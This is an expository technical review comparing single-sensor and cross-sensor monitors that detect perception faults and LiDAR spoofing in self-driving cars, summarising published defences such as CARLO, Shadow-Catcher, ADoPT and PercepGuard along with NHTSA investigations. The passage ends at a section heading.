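# Monitoring Self-Driving Car Perception: Checking One Sensor on Its Own or Comparing Several

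## Sensors, perception faults and what a monitor does

A self-driving car's perception software builds a picture of the road from sensor data many times a second. Planning software uses this picture to choose a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, points out that each stage takes the output of the one before it as correct. An error in perception can therefore reach the steering, throttle and brakes uncorrected.

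A perception monitor is a component that runs while the car drives and checks whether the perception output is reliable. Some monitors are single-sensor checks, which look for signs of a problem in one sensor's data. Others are discrepancy monitors, which raise an alarm when data from two or more sensors conflict about the scene. Which approach works better depends largely on how the sensors fail, which in turn depends on what they measure.

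### What each sensor measures

A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels. It captures more meaningful detail than any other sensor on the car, such as lane paint, brake lights and the words on a sign. But it does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry, for instance from how large a car appears in the image. A camera also emits no light, so darkness, a low sun, fog or a raindrop on the lens can spoil the picture.

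LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that returns after time *t* has hit an object at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a pulse reflected by a car 8 metres away returns after about 53 nanoseconds. One scan yields a point cloud, a set of 3D points marking where the pulses hit something. LiDAR works in the dark and captures shapes precisely, but it doesn't record colour and its points become sparser with distance. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, very dark surfaces absorb them, and mud on the sensor's window blocks them. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) compares LiDAR, radar and cameras, and lists LiDAR as the most expensive and cameras as the cheapest.

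Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects them. It also uses the shift in frequency to measure directly how fast an object is approaching or receding. Darkness hardly affects it, and fog and rain affect it much less than they affect the optical sensors. However, radar point clouds are sparser than LiDAR's and trace the outlines of objects poorly. Metal reflects radar strongly, while wood is nearly transparent to it, according to *AD²* (2026). A radar echo that bounces off a wall or a guardrail on its way back can make an object appear where there is none.

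Engineers call each kind of sensor a modality. The usual argument for carrying several is that their weak points differ.

### From raw data to a list of objects

A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, turns camera pixels or LiDAR points into a list of objects. Each entry has a box marking the object's position, a confidence score and often a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". For a camera, the box may be a rectangle in the image; for a LiDAR, it is a 3D box in space. The software normally discards entries whose score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold discards fewer real objects but keeps more false detections.

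Sensor fusion combines the data or detections of several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Early fusion combines the data before detection. For example, the software might project every LiDAR point onto the camera image, so that each point has both a distance and a colour, and pass the combined data to a single detector. The projection requires the exact position and orientation of the two sensors relative to each other, which calibration determines. Many designs first extract features (intermediate numerical descriptions) from each sensor and then merge those. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this as a separate, mid-level category, and finds that most recent camera-radar models use it. Like early fusion, it merges the sensors' information before detection, which is the property that matters here.

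In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system compares the resulting lists of objects. One common method projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image, then divides the area it shares with a camera box by the total area the two cover. If that ratio exceeds a set threshold, the boxes count as the same object. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, takes a similar approach. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes how Apollo's camera, LiDAR and radar modules each detect and track obstacles independently before a probabilistic step merges the results.

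Late fusion produces a separate list of detected objects for each sensor, and a discrepancy monitor can compare these lists with little extra work. Early fusion produces only one list, so a designer who wants a comparison must add detectors or work with the raw data.

Fusion is not itself a monitor. A good fusion algorithm may rely on the radar when fog blinds the camera and still produce a correct scene, without anyone learning that the camera has stopped contributing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how these three sensors fail, observes that such methods mask the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor.

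### Four kinds of fault

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last of which have several interacting causes. This suits an engineer tracing a root cause. For comparing monitors, it is more useful to sort faults by where the car's picture of the road first goes wrong, which gives four kinds.

Degradation is a loss of sensor quality caused by glare, fog, dust, dirt, blockage or hardware faults. It affects the data before any detector processes it. A monitor has to catch two kinds of problem, which fall under different safety standards. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, such as a failing laser diode. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is inadequate for the situation, such as when the sun is low.

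Perception can fail on an unusual object even when the sensor data are fine. Networks learn from examples and can go badly wrong on inputs unlike those examples, called out-of-distribution inputs. Antonante and colleagues count this as a failure even though the code runs without error. In one of their simulations, the camera detector on a car running Apollo never reports a deer crossing the road in front of it. Apollo's detectors look for things like cars, trucks and bicycles.

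Detectors also make mistakes on clean data of ordinary scenes. A network may miss a pedestrian in a sharp daylight image for no identifiable reason. A monitor that checks sensor quality has trouble catching these errors because the sensor's data are sound.

Spoofing means deliberately making a sensor record something false. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a LiDAR so that false points appear in its point cloud. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) considers attacks that add as many as 200 points in the shape of a car, cyclist or pedestrian, which detectors then accept as real. Spoofing differs from faults caused by fog because an attacker who knows about the monitor can design the false data to get past it.

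### Ghost objects and missed objects

Whatever their origin, faults affect planning mostly through the list of objects that perception reports. The list may include a ghost object, which does not exist, or leave out a real one, called a missed object. All four kinds of fault can cause either error.

| Fault | A ghost object | A missed object |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | An insect on a camera lens turns into a huge obstacle | Fog thins the point cloud until a distant car leaves too few points |
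| Unfamiliar object | A life-size photograph of a cyclist on a van passes for a cyclist | A deer matches nothing the detector has learned |
| Detector error on good data | A hard-edged shadow passes for an obstacle | The network overlooks a pedestrian in plain view |
| Spoofing | Injected laser points form a car | A sticker with a crafted pattern suppresses a detection |

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) shows a car's 360-degree view with a giant fly in it.

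A missed object is dangerous because the car treats occupied space as free and may drive into it. A ghost object makes the car brake hard or swerve for nothing, and the danger then comes from traffic behind or alongside it. Nascimento and colleagues compared the two faults in a simulation where a car had to cross a street through the gaps in a line of five vehicles travelling at up to 54 km/h. Over 18,356 runs, they either left the object list alone or altered it between perception and control, for example by deleting a real vehicle or inserting a ghost. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.20 and ghost vehicles by 2.23, from baseline odds of about 1 in 100. However, ghosts reduced the average minimum distance to the nearest vehicle slightly more, by 1.60 metres compared with 1.42 metres for missed vehicles, from a baseline of 8.62 metres.

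The ranking is plausible, but the exact ratios should not be generalized far beyond that intersection. When the tampering involved the third vehicle in the line, the odds of a collision fell to about a quarter of the baseline. The set-up also could not capture the rear-end crashes that sudden braking can cause, because all the other traffic came from the side.

Road data support this. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated both problems in Tesla cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 vehicles. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. The agency did not establish what the software had detected, though many complaints mentioned sunny roads with shadows. It identified no collisions and cited a "low demonstrated hazard".

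NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The crashes happened in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. While reviewing Tesla's responses, the agency found additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

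The mild assessment of phantom braking may not apply to vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, because in the cases behind it, drivers typically overrode the car by pressing the accelerator.

### Detecting, identifying, responding

A monitor has up to three tasks: detecting that something is wrong, identifying what, and triggering a response. Antonante and colleagues define the first two using a list, drawn up by the designer, of every way each module and each output can fail. Fault detection decides whether at least one of those failures is happening now, and fault identification (often called "isolation" in robotics papers) decides which ones are. Identification is harder, since solving it also solves detection. It matters because some faults are more serious than others. For example, missing a pedestrian straight ahead is more serious than misjudging the position of a car on the far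 side of a divided highway.

The right response depends on the fault and the vehicle, and Antonante and colleagues leave the choice to the system's designer. A car might warn the driver, hand over control, slow down or stop. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses two monitors in pursuit of a more ambitious goal, a "fail-operational" vehicle that keeps working safely after a fault.

Any response to a perception fault takes time. Tesla's "degradation detection system", introduced when the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, is a single-sensor check in everyday use. It should notice when the cameras' performance has dropped and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026),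 NHTSA therefore asks how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view and its recognition, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and the system's disengagement. In the deer simulation, the margin was comfortable. The radar reported the deer and the camera did not, and the resulting alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds of full braking to stop.

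Two numbers describe how well a monitor detects. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases in which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often it warns when nothing is wrong. In symbols, with TP for true alarms, FN for faults the monitor let pass, FP for false alarms and TN for correct silences:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate mean little on their own, since a monitor that never stops warning has a perfect detection rate. The false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Cho and colleagues report that their LiDAR check detects over 85% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 10% per frame (one scan). For a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, 10% per frame would come to 3,600 false alarms per hour, and even 1% would come to 360. Many of those would arrive in bursts that a designer could merge into one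 warning, but a per-frame rate that looks low can still mean frequent false alarms on the road. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common faults are as well as on the monitor. When faults are rare, precision can be poor even with a low false-alarm rate.

### A car 8 metres ahead, or an empty road

We can compare the two families using one example. A car is driving along a street when its LiDAR reports another car 8 metres ahead, but its camera shows empty road.

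The disagreement must be resolved quickly. At the maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared that Antonante and colleagues assume for their simulated car, a vehicle can stop within 8 metres only from about 35 km/h or less, even with no reaction time. The car must brake immediately if the LiDAR is right, but if the camera is right, braking would be a needless stop in front of any traffic behind. An attacker could have created the LiDAR points, but glare could also have hidden a real car from the camera, or the camera's detector could have missed the car in a clear image.

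A single-sensor check on the LiDAR would examine only the point cloud. A solid car stops laser beams from reaching the area behind it, so the check could look for that shadow. It could also use earlier scans to see whether the object approached along a believable path or suddenly appeared 8 metres away. Or it could measure how far the scan departs from the normal data that a model has learned. A separate check on the camera would examine only the image, looking for glare, blur, dirt or other abnormalities.

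A discrepancy monitor might project the LiDAR's box onto the image, look for a camera detection in the same place, and raise an alarm if there is none. If both sensors cover that patch of road at the same moment, the alarm is justified, because the road cannot be both blocked and empty. But the mismatch alone does not show which sensor is wrong.

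## Checking one sensor against physics and motion

Suppose the LiDAR reports a car 8 metres ahead but the camera shows an empty road. A single-sensor check on the LiDAR uses only the LiDAR data to test whether the reported car behaves like a solid object. The check relies on a physical invariant, a property that every real object must show in the data, such as blocking the laser beams that hit it.

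A check on the LiDAR alone keeps working when glare has blinded the camera. It also avoids the requirements of comparing two sensors, which must cover the same patch of road at the same moment and remain calibrated to each other. For example, if an oncoming car closes at 30 metres per second, it moves 1.5 metres closer during a 50-millisecond gap between the camera image and the LiDAR scan.

Checking one sensor against physics and motion also doesn't depend on a vote among sensors. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, object to defences based on sensor fusion because these assume that most of the sensors are not under attack. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, neither has a majority. When a LiDAR check fails, it suggests a problem with the LiDAR's data or its detector, usually involving one particular object.

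The case for checking one sensor against physics and motion is strongest for spoofing attacks. An attacker with a laser can copy the shape of a car, but the copy passes the check only if it is consistent with the rest of the scan, most of which the attacker can't control.

### How a few points pass for a car

A spoofing device beside the road picks up the LiDAR's pulses and fires back pulses of its own, with a delay that sets how far away the false points appear. In 2020 the best devices could add about 200 points to a scan, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. A real car at close range returns far more. Hau and colleagues counted the average number of points per object in KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe made with a 64-beam LiDAR, and compared them with a clear patch of road:

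| Distance from the LiDAR | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty road, 2 m × 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 | 1,295 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 | 196 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 | 103 |

Detectors accept the copies with few points anyway. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) traces this to a gap in what detectors learn. They learn to recognize real cars that return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, but they don't learn to check whether either reason applies. The attack copies the points from such a car and places them just in front of the victim's car. It succeeded around 80% of the time on average.

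Their countermeasure, CARLO, checks whether laser beams pass through the reported car. It takes the wedge of space that the beams aimed at the car's box sweep out, and computes

r = returns from behind the box / all returns in the wedge

A real car stops nearly all the beams that reach it, so r stays close to zero. Going by the KITTI averages, about 2,000 beams would enter the box of a ghost 8 metres ahead, and the attacker could overwrite 200 of them. If the other 1,800 carry on and bounce off the road or a building, r is 0.9. Even if half of those never come back, r is 0.82. CARLO rejects any object whose r exceeds a fixed threshold. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) later retested CARLO with thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

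CARLO's second measure divides the box into small cells and calculates the share that are free space. A real car's body blocks the beams from reaching most of its box, so few cells can count as free, whereas beams pass straight through a ghost's box.

In the original tests, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. Hau and colleagues report that CARLO takes 100 milliseconds to run on average, which is as long as the interval between scans for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second.

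Sun and colleagues also built the same idea into a detector, SVF. It first uses the LiDAR's viewpoint, which shows what blocks what, to score every point in the scan, then passes the points and their scores to a standard detector. SVF reduced the attack's success rate further, to about 2.3%. But it replaces the detector rather than monitoring it, so a carmaker would have to retrain the whole network. Hau and colleagues add that SVF recognizes real objects less accurately, which they consider more dangerous than letting some ghosts through.

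### The shadow behind the car 8 metres ahead

CARLO works better for cars than for pedestrians because it relies on large boxes that should be full of points. A real pedestrian 10 to 15 metres away returns only about 207 points, roughly as many as an attacker could inject in 2020. Hau and colleagues therefore built Shadow-Catcher to check the region behind the object, where a solid body of any size leaves a gap in the point cloud.

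The first step is to work out where the shadow should be. Its sides follow the lines from the LiDAR past the outermost corners of the object's box. Its length follows from similar triangles. If the LiDAR sits at height *H*, and the object has height *h* and a far end at distance *d*, then the beam that just clears the top of the object meets the road a further distance *l* behind it:

l = d × h / (H − h)

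Suppose the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the reported car is 1.5 metres tall, with its near end 8 metres away and its far end 12 metres away. The shadow should be 12 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 36 metres long. An object that reaches the LiDAR's height casts a shadow with no end, so the software caps the length.

A real shadow is rarely quite empty. Branches and road signs overhang it, and the box may not fit the object exactly. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines only the lowest 20 centimetres above the road, and weights each point there by its position. Let *u* be how far the point lies from the start of the shadow to its end, and *v* how far it lies from the centre line to the nearest edge, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The published equations then simplify to

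weight = 0.5^((u + v)/α)

score = (average weight − m) / (1 − m), with m = 0.5^(2/α)

where α sets how fast the weights fall. Points directly behind the object push the score towards 1, and points in the far corners push it towards 0. A score above 0.2 marks the shadow as abnormal.

If the car 8 metres ahead is real, it blocks the beams and the score stays low. The camera has then missed a car, and the vehicle must brake. If the car is a ghost, the LiDAR still records points from the road behind it. The LiDARs in these tests record only the strongest echo of each beam, so each injected point removes one real point further back, and 200 injected points can remove at most 200. A single 2-by-2-metre patch of clear road at that distance returns 288 points, and the shadow covers many such patches. The attacker therefore cannot remove all the points in the shadow, so the object fails the check.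 In this example, the check shows that the camera was right, which comparing the two sensors alone could not do.

Because the score is an average, one stray point in the wrong place can make a real car's shadow look abnormal, and an attacker could inject that point on purpose. To address this, Shadow-Catcher has a further stage that groups the points in an abnormal shadow into clusters and passes the number and density of the clusters to a small classifier. Among real objects, 86.2% had no clusters in their shadow, compared with 4.4% of ghosts. The classifier was right about 96% of the time, and an attacker needed at least 200 points to make a real object's shadow look like a ghost's. Mirrors, which deflect the beams, can also create a false shadow.

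In 120 KITTI scenes, the researchers found shadows behind 597 of 607 real objects. They then inserted a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead in 600 scenes. Shadow-Catcher caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. It took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on a desktop processor. The missed fakes mostly stood where the LiDAR had received no returns from the road, so there was already a gap behind them. The false alarms came from larger objects standing behind smaller ones.

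These figures are probably optimistic. Hau and colleagues edited the ghosts into recordings instead of creating them with a laser, and they took the boxes from KITTI's hand-made labels instead of a detector. A real detector's boxes are looser, and a badly placed box puts the shadow in the wrong place. The test also has a short range, because beyond 10 metres the point cloud thins out so much that 200 injected points could produce a fake with a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's density.

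### Too few points for the distance

Xiao and colleagues directly use the fact that the copies have few points. They plotted 1,000 real KITTI cars against 1,000 forged ones and found that the density of points on a real car is roughly inversely proportional to its distance. The forged cars did not follow this pattern, and many were both close and sparse, which is rare for real cars.

In rare cases, a real car is also close and sparse because another car half hides it, and a simple cut-off would reject it. The local objectness predictor therefore learns the pattern from examples. It divides the scene into vertical pillars with a base of 1 metre by 1 metre and trains a small network to predict whether each pillar contains part of a real object, given the positions, brightness and distances of the points inside. The network trains on the standard labels of a detection dataset, so it needs no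 new labels or examples of attacks. When the detector reports a car, the method checks the predictions for the pillars under its box and discards the detection if too few of them are predicted to contain part of a real object.

Judging the parts separately can expose a fake. Attackers optimize it until the detector's confidence in the whole object is high, but this doesn't ensure that each square metre looks right.

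The tests covered three detectors and three attacks, including Sun and colleagues' copied cars and a specially shaped roadside object that makes the detector report a car. In most combinations, the predictor removed at least 70% of the forged cars. The best earlier defence removed less than 30%, with a similar loss of detector accuracy. The earlier defences included CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, so figures like 5.5% and 94% did not hold for other attacks and detectors. CARLO still did best against the attack it was designed for.

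Even on clean data, with no spoofing, adding the predictor raised the detectors' precision on cars (the share of reported cars that were real) by 2.78 to 7.12%. It did this by removing ghosts that the detectors report without any attack. Xiao and colleagues also ran the predictor inside Baidu's Apollo software in a driving simulator, where it helped in both normal and attacked drives.

### Objects with no past

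A ghost that passes every test on a single scan may still fail a test that compares several. Comparing scans is an older idea than the checks above. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) credits Davidson and colleagues with proposing in 2016 that a drone detect false inputs by using its previous LiDAR frames to model how objects move.

In *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) developed a check called 3D-TC2. It turns recent scans into flat images, predicts how the things in them will move, and compares the prediction with the boxes the detector reports next. It treats a box as suspect if it predicted no object there. They reported a detection rate above 98% for fake cars, with a recall of 91%, and a speed of 41 scans per second, which is fast enough for a LiDAR that scans ten times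 a second. But the data came from the smallest version of nuScenes, another set of driving recordings. It has ten scenes of 20 seconds each, a little over three minutes of driving, which is too short to include many of the situations that confuse a motion predictor.

ADoPT, the check by Cho and colleagues, works on raw points instead of boxes. For each pair of consecutive scans, it estimates how every point moved. It represents the motion with a small neural network, which it fits from scratch for each pair by minimizing a loss with two terms. The first term is small when the estimated motion brings points close to points in the next scan. The second penalizes neighbouring points in the same cluster for moving differently. Without the second term, injected points distort the estimate, because real points appear to have moved towards them.

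ADoPT uses these motions to project the last ten scans forward to the present, producing a dense prediction of the next scan. It overlays the new scan on the prediction, groups nearby points into clusters, and discards every cluster that includes a predicted point. The earlier scans don't account for the clusters that remain. A clean scan should leave none, but in practice clean scans averaged 4.31 on the resulting measure, compared with 35.34 for attacked scans. The alarm threshold was 15.

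Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes. "Dense" attacks added up to 200 points and "sparse" ones up to 64. Because 3D-TC2 depends on a detector's boxes, they tried it with two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND:

| Measure | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fake pedestrians caught | 95.2% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
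| Dense fake cyclists caught | 98.3% | 45.8% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Dense fake cars caught | 97.2% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 48.0% |
| False alarms per clean frame, dense settings | 4.5% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Sparse fake cars caught | 85.4% | 84.2% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| False alarms per clean frame, sparse settings | 9.3% | 16.3% | 16.6% | 47.9% |

In this test, CARLO raised an alarm on about half of all frames whether or not they contained a fake, so its alarms were almost useless. Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao worked on both CARLO and ADoPT, which makes an unfair retest by a rival less likely. Cho and colleagues say the checks fail because they rely on the detector's boxes, which fit loosely and sometimes contain nothing. The LiDAR in nuScenes also has only 32 beams, half as many as KITTI's, so each object returns fewer points.

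Part of the gap arises because these rates are per frame, and one wrongly rejected object makes the whole frame count as an error. If Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% error rate per object held in scans with ten real objects, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one object in about half of those scans.

The sparse test may be unfair to the older checks for a different reason. Fewer than 21% of the sparse fakes fooled the detector. It drew no boxes around the rest, so a check that works on boxes had nothing to test. Missing those fakes does no harm, because the detector had already ignored them.

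ADoPT also has weaknesses. Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for dense and sparse attacks, but on the road the type of attack isn't known in advance. Fake objects that touch a real object merge with its cluster and go undetected, although the real object already gives the car a reason to avoid that spot. More seriously, the tests covered only fakes that appear in a single scan. If ADoPT misses a fake object once, that object becomes part of the earlier data it compares with the next scan. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting fake points as soon as ADoPT detects them, but this helps only if it detects them the first time they appear.

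ADoPT is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds on a server with a 2018 graphics card. Merging nearby points cut this to 0.7 seconds but reduced detection accuracy to about 87% of its original level. The highest speed from which the example car could stop within 8 metres is 35 km/h. At that speed, it travels about 20 metres in 2.1 seconds and nearly 7 metres in 0.7 seconds, so either result would come too late to decide whether to brake. Newer hardware would shorten the delay, but to keep up with the LiDAR, the check would have to process each scan within a tenth of a second.

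### Does the object move like its label?

Camera images show motion, though they contain no laser shadows. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller et al., 2023) uses this motion to catch objects with the wrong label. In the attack it considers, someone mounts a screen on the back of a car and displays a pattern that makes the detector in the car behind report a person, which could trigger hard braking on a highway.

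The monitor PercepGuard uses the label and the track (a sequence of boxes over time) that perception software already produces for each object. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, receives only the position and size of each box and predicts what kind of object would move that way. Pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes that usually stay near the edges of the image, while cars have wider boxes and cross an intersection faster. If the network's prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Because PercepGuard doesn't use the image's pixels, the check doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the detector.

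On BDD100K, a large set of real driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of tracked objects and caught over 99% of attacks by people unaware of it. Attackers who knew about it could also distort the shape of the box, which cut the detection rate to 85.67% with the largest patches. Man and colleagues responded by adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs, so a "person" who keeps pace with a car on a highway is implausible whatever the shape of the box. In a simulator, this raised the detection rate against informed attackers to 99%, with false alarms on about 8% of objects. The car's own speed helped more than the relative speed, which normally comes from a LiDAR or radar. PercepGuard can therefore get most of the benefit from a wheel-speed sensor, without a second view of the road. In outdoor trials with a real screen and a projector, it detected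 43 of 45 attacks.

The researchers say it needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the BDD100K videos they used run at 5 frames per second, so five frames span about a second. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so five frames at 30 frames per second might not give an equally reliable answer.

Several of the same researchers later developed *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which checks an object's parts. They report that attackers need disturbances 30 times stronger to evade it than in earlier attacks on object trackers. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect a wrong label, and is designed to do so fast enough for a moving vehicle.

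### Checks inside the sensor

All of these checks begin after the LiDAR has accepted a false pulse as an echo. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes two features of recent LiDAR models that are meant to reject the pulse before that happens.

Many recent LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses. To make a fake car appear at a chosen distance, an attacker must know when the LiDAR will fire in each direction and time the false echoes to match. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimetres. If the LiDAR shifted each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, the fake car's points would scatter over 15 metres.

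Some LiDARs also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives their pulses a signature. Manufacturers introduced it so that LiDARs on neighbouring cars would not interfere with each other. They don't publish the details, but the signature is probably the interval between two consecutive pulses, and the LiDAR accepts only echoes with the right interval. A longer signature would be harder to fake, but it requires more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power over the same time, which may harm people's eyes. Because the available power is limited, using more of it for signatures also shortens the range.

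Random timing largely defeats the injected cars that CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT were designed to catch, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making real objects disappear. An attacker who fires pulses very rapidly doesn't need to know the timing, and some of the pulses will match the LiDAR's signature by chance. With a refined version of this attack, Sato and colleagues removed at least 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on three commercial LiDARs, even where pulse fingerprinting was used.

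Many cars may still carry older LiDARs, and attacks on these have grown stronger. Hau and colleagues traced a rise in the number of points that researchers could inject, from 10 to 100 to 200 by 2020. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 1,000 into the LiDAR of a car driving at 60 km/h. On KITTI's LiDAR, that is more than a real car returns at 10 to 15 metres, and over twice what a real pedestrian returns at 5 to 10 metres. The results from 2020 to 2023 assume an attacker who can inject only a limited number of points, so they are weak evidence of what the same checks would catch today.

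Other researchers look for traces that a false pulse leaves in the received light. *Intensity-Aware Chosen Pattern Injection LiDAR Spoofing Attack* (Sako, Sato and colleagues, 2024) observes that injected points tend to be unnaturally bright. This clue is useful only while attackers ignore it, and the attack in the paper takes brightness into account. *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also argues for detecting spoofing in the physical signal instead of relying on the perception model.

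*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to attacks on moving vehicles. Its method analyses the raw waveform, the full record of light reaching the receiver, before the LiDAR reduces it to a list of points. The waveform shows more about each pulse than its arrival time. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that paper, calls the method effective but points out that commercial LiDARs rarely give access to the waveform. For now, LiDAR manufacturers could use the method, but a company that buys finished sensors could not add it.

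### Why missed objects slip through

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher, the objectness predictor and 3D-TC2 all test each object on the detector's list. They can remove objects but not add them, so if the detector misses a real car, they have no box to test. PercepGuard has the same limitation because it needs a track. In the example, it could not check whether the camera had missed the car ahead, because the camera's list contains nothing at that spot.

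ADoPT looks for points that suddenly appear with no trace in earlier frames, and it doesn't use the list. A hidden object is present in earlier frames but missing from the current one, and Cho and colleagues leave attacks that hide objects to future work.

The same physics could in principle reveal missing objects. A gap in the point cloud with nothing in front of it suggests that something is blocking the beams, and a cluster that vanishes in the middle of an open road is suspicious. But both signs can have ordinary causes. Parts of a normal road return no points, which is why Shadow-Catcher missed some fakes, and real cars often disappear behind trucks.

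These checks can even cause the car to miss real objects if it deletes whatever fails them. Xiao and colleagues consider this risk acceptable, arguing that wrongly deleting a distant object has little effect on the car's next move and that tracking software smooths over occasional errors. In a typical system running at 30 frames per second, the tracker accepts a new object after 6 consecutive frames and drops an old one only after 60 frames without a match, so it keeps tracking a real vehicle that disappears for a few frames.

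That holds for random errors in objects already being tracked. A pedestrian who just stepped out from behind a van has no track yet, and a single wrong deletion restarts the count. Errors can also persist, because a larger object behind a smaller one spoils the smaller one's shadow in scan after scan. In simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision more than twice as much as ghosts did. It would be safer to treat a failed check as a reason to slow down or look again, and to keep the object on the list until other evidence rules it out.

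## Learning what normal data from one sensor looks like

Checks on shadows and motion rely on an engineer choosing the right physical property in advance. Another kind of single-sensor check uses a model trained on recordings of normal driving and raises an alarm when new data differ too much from them. Such a model can score every point in a LiDAR scan or every pixel in an image, so it doesn't need a detector to draw a box around an object first. In principle, it could catch a deer that matches none of the detector's classes.

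### Two scores for unfamiliar data

Classifier uncertainty measures how poorly something fits the known classes. A network that labels LiDAR points gives each point one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the classes are car, pedestrian and road, logits of 6, 2 and 1 give "car" a probability of about 98%. The uncertainty is 1 minus the highest probability, or about 0.02. With logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, "car" is still the most likely class but gets only about 40%, so the uncertainty rises to about 0.60. Other versions use the highest logit directly or combine the outputs of several trained networks (a deep ensemble).

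Reconstruction error measures how badly a model reproduces its input. An autoencoder compresses the input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it has trained only on normal data, it should rebuild normal data well and distort anything else. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the usual definition for an input of *n* numbers *x*, rebuilt as *x̂*:

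error = (1/n) × Σ (x − x̂)²

Either score needs a threshold. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fits a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, to the errors on normal driving. It sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal errors, the false-alarm rate, exceeds it. In its worked example, a shape parameter of 15 and a false-alarm rate of 1% put the threshold at about 1.7 times the average normal error. If that average is 0.040, the threshold is 0.068, so a frame with an error of 0.050 passes and one with 0.090 raises an alarm.

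At ten frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame still means hundreds of false alarms per hour. Allowing only one per hour would raise the threshold to about 2.4 times the average error, or 0.096, if the curve still fits that far into its tail. The frame with an error of 0.090 would then pass as normal. Normal data are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate depends on anomalies that nobody has recorded yet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose a threshold without examples of those anomalies.

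### Confident mistakes and faithful copies

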